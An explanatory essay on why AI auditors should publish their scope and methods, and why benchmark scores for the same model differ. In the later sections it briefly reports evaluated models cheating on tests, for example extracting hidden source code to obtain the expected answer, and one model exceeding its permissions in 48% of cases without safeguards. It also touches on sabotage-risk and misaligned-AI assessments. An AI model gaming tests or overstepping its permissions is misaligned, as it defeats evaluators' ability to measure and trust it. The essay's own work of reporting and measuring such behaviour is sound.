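# Publishing the scope and methods of AI audits

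## What an AI audit is and why its scope and method should be published

An AI audit is a formal examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, that ends in a reported judgement. The judgement may be that a hiring tool complies with discrimination law, or that a company follows its own safety policy. Most people who rely on an audit see only the report, and often only its conclusion.

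In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, argued that AI auditors should also publish their scope (what they examined and what they left out) and their method (how they gathered evidence, scored it and drew conclusions from it). The NTIA thought this mattered most where benchmarks are not standardised and audits differ, as was true of AI in 2024 and largely still is.

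### The vocabulary, by way of an example

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines, and a hospital group wants to know whether it is safe to offer. The company, called the developer, hires an outside firm, called the auditor. The auditor asks the chatbot 1,000 written questions with agreed answers and counts the correct replies. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like this one, is called a benchmark. The auditor also pays some pharmacists to spend two days trying to get the chatbot to give dangerous advice, which is called red-teaming. The benchmark run and the red-teaming are each an evaluation, meaning a single test procedure. In the audit, the auditor uses both evaluations, and perhaps the developer's complaint records, to conclude that the chatbot is "fit for use".

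To judge whether a system is fit for use, an auditor needs audit criteria, the requirements or claims to compare the evidence against. One criterion might be that 98% of a medical chatbot's answers about dosage are correct. Criteria might come from the developer's advertising, a law, or a standard, which is a published set of requirements or practices that many parties share. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of standard: AI standards, which set out what a system or its vendor must do, and AI audit standards, which set out how auditors must conduct an audit. In the chatbot example, an AI standard would set the 98% threshold, and an audit standard would specify who writes the questions and how many times the auditor asks each one.

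Regulators and the public also have a stake in the audit. A regulator may require it, set the criteria or use the findings as evidence. The public, in this case the patients, bears the consequences and can test almost nothing for itself.

People use the word "audit" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based, yet they also discuss internal audits, which a company's own staff carry out and whose results outsiders seldom see. The Mozilla Foundation defines audits as "evaluations with an expectation for accountability", which doesn't specify a method. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call the whole "AI audit" ecosystem "muddled and imprecise". Readers who see a report labeled an audit therefore still know rather little about what the auditors did.

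### The NTIA's argument

The NTIA asked for public comments on AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,440. About 175 came from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, and nearly half of those were from industry. The passage on disclosure is in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the NTIA report that followed.

Developers know their own systems and have ready access to the material needed to evaluate them, and the NTIA acknowledged that their internal evaluations were more mature at the time than anything outsiders could offer. But a company may judge itself leniently, and it often keeps the results private. Some industry commenters warned that compulsory publication would make internal reviews less thorough, a concern the NTIA took seriously. Self-assessment is useful but unlikely to be enough, so independent evaluation has to supplement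 it.

An independent evaluation called an audit needs criteria, and the NTIA identified two forms it could take. In the simpler form, the auditor answers yes or no to whether the system meets a requirement or performs as the developer claims. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit criteria, wanted AI audits to stay as close to this form as possible, because auditors may one day be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors already are. A yes-or-no finding also suits enforcement. The NTIA's companion chapter, *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), points out that consumer protection law already offers remedies against false commercial claims.

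Two other commenters leaned toward the same position for different reasons. Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm, argued that auditors should measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do rather than against narrowly scoped benchmarks. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) described certification as a judgment of whether a development process met criteria that the certifying body "has publicly defined". When the criteria are public, people can understand a bare "yes" because they can look up what was assessed.

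Where no consensus standard exists, the audit may become a judgement on many factors. The auditor has to decide which factors count, how to measure each one and how to weigh a good result on accuracy against a poor one on privacy. The NTIA's list of what an audit should cover includes the provenance of the data, the company's internal controls, the mitigation of risks and the documentation. Most of the items depend on the word "adequate" or "sufficient", so two competent auditors could apply the list to the same chatbot and disagree without either making a mistake.

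The NTIA therefore concluded that disclosure of scope and methodology is critical in either form of audit, and especially in the many-factor form, "to enable comprehension, comparison, and credibility". The agency did not elaborate on these three benefits, but a report can provide one without the others.

Comprehension means that the reader knows what the judgement is about. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes how it fails when a developer hires a firm, the two agree on a narrow scope, the firm issues a favourable report, and customers mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but this misunderstanding can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. If the medicine chatbot's auditor tested only adult doses, "fit for use" is an honest summary, but a parent who reads it may dangerously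 assume that it covers children's doses too.

Two audit reports can each be clear and still not be comparable. Suppose one auditor reports that a chatbot answered 96% of questions correctly and another reports 91% for a rival product. If the first used multiple-choice questions and the second had pharmacists grade free-text answers, the product that scored 91% may well be better. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, told the NTIA that a consistent report format matters because it lets readers compare reports across engagements.

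Publishing a method makes an auditor more credible because the auditor risks having mistakes found. Somebody may repeat the test and get a different answer, or notice that the sample was too small. In its *Recommendations* chapter (2024), the NTIA asked evaluators who lack consensus standards to "show their work so that they too are subject to evaluation". Publication doesn't guarantee a reliable result, since a clearly described test can still be a bad one. The NTIA generally wanted replicable methods but conceded that trade secrets may make replication difficult.

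The NTIA cited two comments for the sentence about the three goods. One came from Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project, which works on software tools for people who audit algorithms. The NTIA gave a page reference but no quotation. A paper with two Mozilla researchers among its co-authors shows the kind of difficulty the project was dealing with. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners about their tools and described effective auditing as "incredibly difficult" in practice.

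The other comment, which the NTIA quoted in another footnote, came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that was then testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. ARC accepted that a developer must sometimes evaluate its own models because it cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access. In that case, ARC wrote, the developer should state publicly which dangerous capabilities it tests for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. The last item goes beyond scope and method. ARC was writing about internal audits, so its comment supports publication of independent audits only indirectly. But its reasoning also applies to independent audits, because the less outsiders can examine directly, the more they must rely on the published account.

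### Why a financial auditor can be brief

Alan Davidson, who led the NTIA at the time, expected audits to play a role in AI as they do in financial accounting, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems*. The comparison is helpful, partly because it shows how AI audits differ from financial ones.

A financial auditor's report on a company's accounts can be short because it refers to rules and standards instead of restating them. Its core is an opinion that the accounts present the company's position fairly under a named set of accounting rules, and a statement that the auditor followed a named set of auditing standards. The accounting rules determine what counts as revenue or a debt, and the auditing standards govern how the auditor assesses risk, gathers evidence and reports problems. Both are public, so investors can look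 up what the auditor had to do or rely on others who have done so.

Other businesses rely on these reports. The NTIA gave the example of payroll processors, which both use and supply audited reports about processes and controls. The arrangement works because each party can tell where the previous auditor's responsibility ended. The Center for Audit Quality noted that even the standard accountant's report includes the criteria, the level of assurance, the responsibilities of auditor and management, and any limitations. So financial auditors also disclose scope, though they can do it briefly.

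An auditor of the medicine chatbot has fewer established standards and methods to cite than a financial auditor does. Verma and colleagues write that financial auditing has established tools, metrics and processes, while those for AI auditing are still emerging. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, told the NTIA in 2023 that foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which developers build products such as chatbots) had "no established evaluation criteria or methodologies". If an AI auditor publishes only a one-page opinion, readers can't look up the standards and methods behind it as they could for a financial audit. Until such standards and methods exist, the report itself has to include the version of the system, the questions, the scoring and the exclusions. The hospital group also needs these details to work out what it still has to test.

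### The case for standardising instead

One objection to publishing an audit's scope and methods is that it doesn't fix the underlying problem. If the problem is that every AI auditor works differently, the solution is to make them work the same way, and long method sections that few people read seem a poor substitute.

Manheim and colleagues make the fullest case of this kind. They argue that transparency alone does not address risk and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", a show of safety without the substance. They consider external audits better, but say these need credible standards, and that existing standards are inconsistent and soon out of date. They propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would write and keep revising audit standards, with continuing input from the people AI systems affect. Their evidence is mostly analogy with nuclear power, aviation,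 accounting and pharmaceuticals, where an independent body keeps standards from simply following industry practice. Accounting also shows that outside auditors can have extensive internal access while the company keeps its secrets.

The usual reply is that fixed tests of AI go out of date too quickly to be worth standardising, and much of the evidence for this comes from the same paper. In less than a year, OpenAI's ChatGPT switched to a stronger underlying model, then gained the ability to take in images, and then to produce them. An auditor following a standard for the original product would have had no reason to test images. In early 2023, a program named AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model to pursue plans with many steps, a use that no internal audit of the model had tested. A model that can write programs can also become more dangerous without changing, if somebody else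 releases better tools for biological design.

Another weakness of fixed tests is that they leak. Once developers know the questions, these may end up in the training data or influence which version of a model a developer picks. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the benchmark's questions and many of the answers.

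Manheim and colleagues take all this as an argument for a board and against static standards, and they want auditors to examine how developers build a system as well as the finished product. That seems right, but auditors would still need to disclose their scope and methods if a board kept revising its standards. A reader comparing audits from different years would have to know which edition each auditor used and what each one chose where the standard allowed a choice. The board would shorten the list of things to disclose, much as accounting standards have.

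The NTIA treated disclosure and standardization as compatible. In its *Recommendations*, it asked auditors to disclose their methodological choices "with the goal of standardizing such methods". People writing a standard can choose only among the existing methods they can see. The agency also outlined a modular approach, with a common baseline for all audits and extra modules for particular sectors or for foundation models.

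ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, considers the automation of AI research the capability most likely to make frontier development outpace any fixed cycle of standards review. It proposes that developers file quarterly disclosures on this automation and report material changes within four business days. Those filings would go confidentially to the federal government, so they would do little to help outside readers of an audit.

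### How far standardisation had got by December 2026

The most ambitious attempt so far comes from the developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body to test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing such a body. On September 15 OpenAI confirmed the work (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed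 creating their own standards body*).

By late September the planned body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target of launching by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The planned body would instead be led by industry, and Manheim and colleagues think such bodies lack credibility.

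Governments have moved more cautiously. In October the UK AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), offered to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it did not want to mandate requirements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three bills in Congress would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up an evaluation regime, though none is law. Commercial auditors have meanwhile begun to build AI audits from existing parts. Desai points to a joint offering from the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and a company named AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's data controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

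Demand for auditors is growing faster than standards for their work. On September 29 the White House released an accord under which developers agree to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it defines neither who qualifies nor what independence requires, so two developers could both comply with audits of very different rigour. A second practitioner called for rules on similar grounds in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

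In early December the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, in the White House's words as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies may well choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any.

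## How audits of the same system reach different results

Two careful auditors can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish very different scores. Sometimes they are answering different questions. For example, one measures how well the medicine chatbot works as patients receive it, while the other measures how well the underlying model could do with every available aid. Sometimes they ask the same question but measure the answer differently, for instance because one grades more strictly. Sometimes they do exactly the same thing and their scores differ by chance.

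Readers seldom notice when results for the same system differ, because they rarely have a second score to compare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Measures with several reports are few and may be unusual, since people are perhaps more likely to rerun tests they already doubt.

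### The model and the questions

One product name can cover several models. Developers keep adjusting a model, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. An auditor can examine only the checkpoint the developer provides.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks (and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center), got different results when it tested two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at the lower of two computing budgets. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that customers could not get the computing power the preview had used. Both sets of scores were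 correct for the models tested.

Benchmarks can also change while keeping the same name. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 42% of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the version released in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and dropped 12. Because faulty problems put full marks out of reach, Epoch AI rescales the old FrontierMath scores when it combines results from many benchmarks, so that the highest achievable score is 100%. With a 43% error rate in the benchmark's main tiers, an old score of 40% becomes about 70%. Anyone who compared a raw 40% from 2025 with a 70% from late 2026 would see a large improvement that may not have happened.

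*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of expert knowledge of the same name, with 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* lists 2,700 questions, and another Scale Labs page lists 2,500, after the test's makers removed questions that models could answer by searching the web.

Evaluators also leave out tasks they can't get to run. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults for a model to repair. OpenAI ran 477 of them for o3 (Epoch AI, *Why benchmarking is hard*), while Epoch runs 484 (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model that scored 70% on 477 tasks would score between 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. The effect is small, but it is as large as many of the gaps that developers advertise.

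### Prompts, scaffolds, attempts and computing budget

Auditors also differ in elicitation, the effort they make to get a model's best performance. The easiest part of this to change is the prompt. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a simple test of 198 multiple-choice questions, Epoch found that popular testing programs use different instructions and different settings for the randomness of the model's output. When Epoch varied both for one of OpenAI's open models, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could have been chance on so few questions. Prompts seem to matter little for current reasoning models on tests like this one, but they mattered more for older models and still matter on long tasks.

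For those long tasks, the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) affects results more than any other choice in the set-up. Epoch reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The programming interface used to connect to the model can also matter. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, which simulates conversations with users.

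The number of attempts can change a score more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An auditor who allows one attempt per task would get a score of about 30%. A second auditor allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. The model then fails a task only if all five attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the score is about 83%. Both auditors could truthfully report their score as the share of tasks the model "solved".

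Real attempts are less independent than this. If a model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Without more data, a reader can't convert a best-of-five score into a single-attempt score, only set limits on it. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled programs do. Its single-attempt score could be anything from about 70% upwards.

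More attempts also use more computing power, which auditors can increase in other ways, such as letting a model reason for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* records that in its December 2024 test, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the computing power. Too low a limit on computing power can also hold a score down. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch raised FrontierMath's limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) tenfold because models increasingly ran into it, and then reran some recent models.

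### Graders, refusals and safeguards

A model's score depends partly on how its answers are graded. When Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on its software-engineering benchmark with the average of two, scores fell by around 4% on average. In January 2026, Epoch found that its own grader had mishandled one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it. That tier has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

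Results differ more when graders apply different standards. SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if the program then passes a set of automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed repairs that had passed. METR reported that the maintainers would not accept many of them into the real code. The right grader depends on whether someone wants to know if the code works or if a professional would accept it.

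Audits of the same chatbot can report different rates of harmful answers because they count refusals differently. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 200 harmful requests. The chatbot refuses 80, answers 96 harmlessly and gives 24 harmful answers. The harmful rate is 12% of all requests, but 20% if the auditor drops the refusals and counts only the 120 replies. A regulator can use the first rate to see how often a harmful request succeeds, and an engineer can use the second to see how often the chatbot's answer is harmful when it doesn't refuse. Dropping unanswered questions from a test of ability also raises the rate, but this makes the model look better because the rate measures correct answers.

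When ARC Prize tested o3 at its high reasoning setting in April 2025, the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the 63 missing answers as failures would have lowered the score to about 30%. The answered tasks also seemed to be the easier ones, so 82% was probably too high even as an estimate of o3's accuracy when it answers. ARC Prize published the figures with a warning and kept them off its leaderboard.

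Developers usually surround a model with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and an auditor can test the model with these on or off. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when it faces a hard or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards. An auditor who tested the product with its safeguards on might accurately report a much lower rate, so a customer can't use the 48% figure to judge how often the product would misbehave.

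### Chance

Even if two auditors agree on all of this, their scores will differ a little, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions an auditor could have asked. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a simple percentage it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70% on 200 questions, it is about 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, which here gives a range of about 64% to 76%.

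When two auditors each use their own 200 questions, both scores vary, and the gap between them has to reach about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If they use the same questions, smaller gaps can be meaningful, because a hard question lowers both scores. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many questions.

Some of the best-known benchmarks have far fewer than 200 questions. When OpenAI announced Astra on September 3, 2026, its web page compared several models on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which by then had 41 private problems. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked changes to the page through archived copies. The score for Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was 87.8% at first, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day, or 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. A 95% interval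 around 83% would extend more than 11 points each way, so chance alone could account for the whole range.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured competitors. But Stanford researchers Anka Reuel (lead author of *Evaluation Cards*) and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions to raise its scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". If a developer runs a noisy test several times and publishes the best result, the score is biased upward, and the usual confidence interval doesn't account for that.

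### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement over a benchmark score involved several of these choices. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, when other models solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 Epoch tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, gave two explanations for the difference between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores: OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, and the set of problems had changed. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power, or that the scores might differ because OpenAI's was for a set of 180 problems and Epoch's was for a set of 290.

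The change of problems doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, and o3 failed every added problem, it would still have scored between 15% and 16%. The rest of the gap has to come from the model, the scaffold, the computing power or chance, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

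The two organisations may have disagreed less than the headlines suggested. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch's lead mathematician pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch did not know why they differed, but listed extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding and majority voting among several answers as possible reasons. The lower score fits Epoch's own result quite well. Most people remembered the higher score, which OpenAI announced without the conditions that would have explained it.

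OpenAI's access to the benchmark also raised suspicion that o3 had an unfair advantage. The company owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Comparing o3's scores on those 50 problems with its scores on the rest would have been a reasonable check.

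### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A 2026 case is easier to interpret because one organisation produced both scores. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested Astra on it with two scaffolds. In the standard one, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, the "Provider Adapter", used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

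| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points with the standard scaffold but by about three with OpenAI's features, so the effects of these choices can't be added up. An auditor who had used only the second scaffold would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters for this model. Getting the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

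ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. That second setup is closer to what a customer might build. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels. OpenAI opens its announcement with a score of 99.9%.

According to Forlini, the draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and the company described changes between draft and publication as normal. The two figures match the table's results for maximum and high effort. OpenAI stated in a disclaimer on its page that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so the change is consistent with its stated rule, but the headline figure is the best of several runs.

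### METR's time horizons

Auditors can even get different results from the same set of test runs. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

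Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much the analyst's decisions affect a model's estimated time horizon. It focuses mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model in March 2026, which had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Correcting a mistake in the fitting method had just lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

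Better results on easy tasks can lower a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it fell to a 50% success rate at a longer task length.

The selection of tasks mattered more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could in principle train on them. Without these tasks, the horizon for Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. METR traced the drop almost entirely to a handful of optimisation problems, a type of work at which this model is unusually strong, and Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Task lengths are also uncertain, because METR often has to estimate how long a person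 would need. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out a reduction as large as 60% or none at all.

In June 2026 a scoring decision had a far larger effect. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that it often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, and doing so here gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

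There is a case for each of these treatments. A model that breaks the rules hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have solved the task within the rules if the loophole had not been there, and finding the loophole is itself a skill. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. A report with only one of the figures would not have shown readers how heavily the result depended on this decision.

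### Which differences disclosure can resolve

When two audits test different things, disclosing their methods is usually enough to explain the different results. A reader who knows about the two scaffolds can accept both of Astra's scores and use the relevant one. The same is true of safeguards. A hospital group buying the medicine chatbot mostly needs results for the complete product, while someone worried about theft of the model needs results with the filters off.

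Differences in measurement are harder to reconcile, and what the auditors publish matters. If they disagree only about counting or analysis, a reader with the result of each run can redo the calculation, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the chatbot that received 200 harmful requests, a reader needs only the numbers of harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals to convert between the 12% and 20% figures.

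A different scaffold, computing budget or model snapshot produces different runs, so measuring the effect of each requires repeating the test and changing one thing at a time. ARC Prize did this with Astra. Outsiders could not do it for o3 on FrontierMath because OpenAI had never released the preview. Fuller disclosure in December 2024 would have ruled out some explanations, but it would not have shown how much each one contributed.

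Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they grouped by model, benchmark and measure were missing at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, and that developers left out more than third parties did. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should also report what has changed about a test when they revise a score.

However, auditors can't disclose a fault they haven't noticed. When Epoch compared companies that host OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, it found that the reasoning setting never reached the model correctly on Amazon Bedrock when requests went through an intermediary, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An auditor using that route would have reported "high reasoning effort" in good faith and been wrong. Repeating the test by another route would have exposed the mistake.

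Disclosure lets readers judge how much results might differ by chance. Forlini found that Astra's rate of hallucination (stating false things as fact) on one of OpenAI's internal tests went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% on the announcement page. A change of that size could easily be chance with 200 test items, but almost certainly not with 5,000. Reuel and Hardy noted that OpenAI's technical document for Astra did not give the number of items, so readers could not tell whether the change was likely to be chance.

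Only more evidence reduces the uncertainty. In January 2026 METR increased its tasks from 170 to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, though METR still considered the interval very wide.

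## Stating what was audited and what was left out

Two audits can disagree because the auditors tested different things, but readers can tell only if each auditor records what it tested in a scope statement. The statement should give what was audited, the exact version and configuration, the dates, the questions, the risks covered, the exclusions, who set these limits, and which changes would make the findings out of date. If an item is missing, readers guess, often too generously.

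### Model, product or company

An auditor can examine a model, a product built on it, or the organisation behind them. For the medicine chatbot, the model is the general-purpose language model it runs on. The product adds the developer's instructions, a database of medicine leaflets and safety filters. The organisation includes the people who protect patients' records, deal with complaints and decide when to release a new version.

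If a report doesn't make clear what was audited, readers tend to assume the audit covered whatever they are dealing with. A hospital group buying the chatbot may take a good result for the model as a good result for the product. But a model that gives the right dose when tested alone can still give the wrong one in the product if the database supplies an outdated leaflet. The opposite mistake is to take a good result for the product, with its filters on, as a good result for the model.

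Findings about a company don't carry over to its products, or vice versa. A developer may fully follow its release policy and still release a bad chatbot because the policy is weak. And a good chatbot is no evidence that the developer's staff can't copy patients' records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for this kind of mistake, in which one part of a system or company is treated as enough to judge the whole. The paper points out that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, for instance through use inside the company. It therefore calls for audits of whole companies, but accepts that a single audit may cover one part if other audits cover the rest. METR (2026) reached a similar view after a project on the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It found periodic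 assessments of a company much more promising for judging these risks than the usual assessment of one model at its release. The two views are not entirely independent, because three METR staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Some audits should cover less than a whole company. An audit of a model can be useful to everyone who builds on that model. An audit of a product is closest to what a buyer needs, but products change often. An audit of a company may include little about any one product because it has so much to cover, but a regulator worried about unreleased models needs a company-wide audit.

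A finding can sometimes extend beyond what was audited, but someone has to argue that it does. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic argued that this judgement also applied to future models within a specified "scope of applicability". Readers can check whether a new model meets stated conditions like these, which they couldn't do with a general assurance about "our models".

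### The other items

An audit report needs to name the exact version of the model tested, because readers otherwise assume that it was the one they use. OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for more than one model. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato had to explain in an online reply that METR had tested gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that this "would be good to specify". The report also needs to give the exact configuration, including tools, filters and computing budget.

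A scope statement needs to give at least the dates when the auditor worked and the period the evidence comes from. A report published in December might draw on tests from September and complaints from the spring. If it gives only the publication date, readers will take the findings as a description of the system in December. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

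Readers also need to know what questions the audit asked, because otherwise they will guess. Suppose the pharmacists who red-teamed the medicine chatbot report that they "found no serious problems". They may only have asked whether they could provoke dangerous advice, but a reader could easily think they had also checked whether a frightened patient would understand the answers. It is best to publish the questions as they stood at the start of the audit, because an auditor who lists only the questions it answered can quietly drop the ones that went badly.

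Brundage and colleagues list four useful categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects that emerge from widespread use, such as addiction to AI. For the medicine chatbot, these might be a user who asks how to poison someone, a wrong dose, a leak of patients' records, and patients who stop consulting their pharmacist. If an auditor tests only for wrong doses and calls the chatbot "safe" without listing the risks covered, readers may believe that all four are under control.

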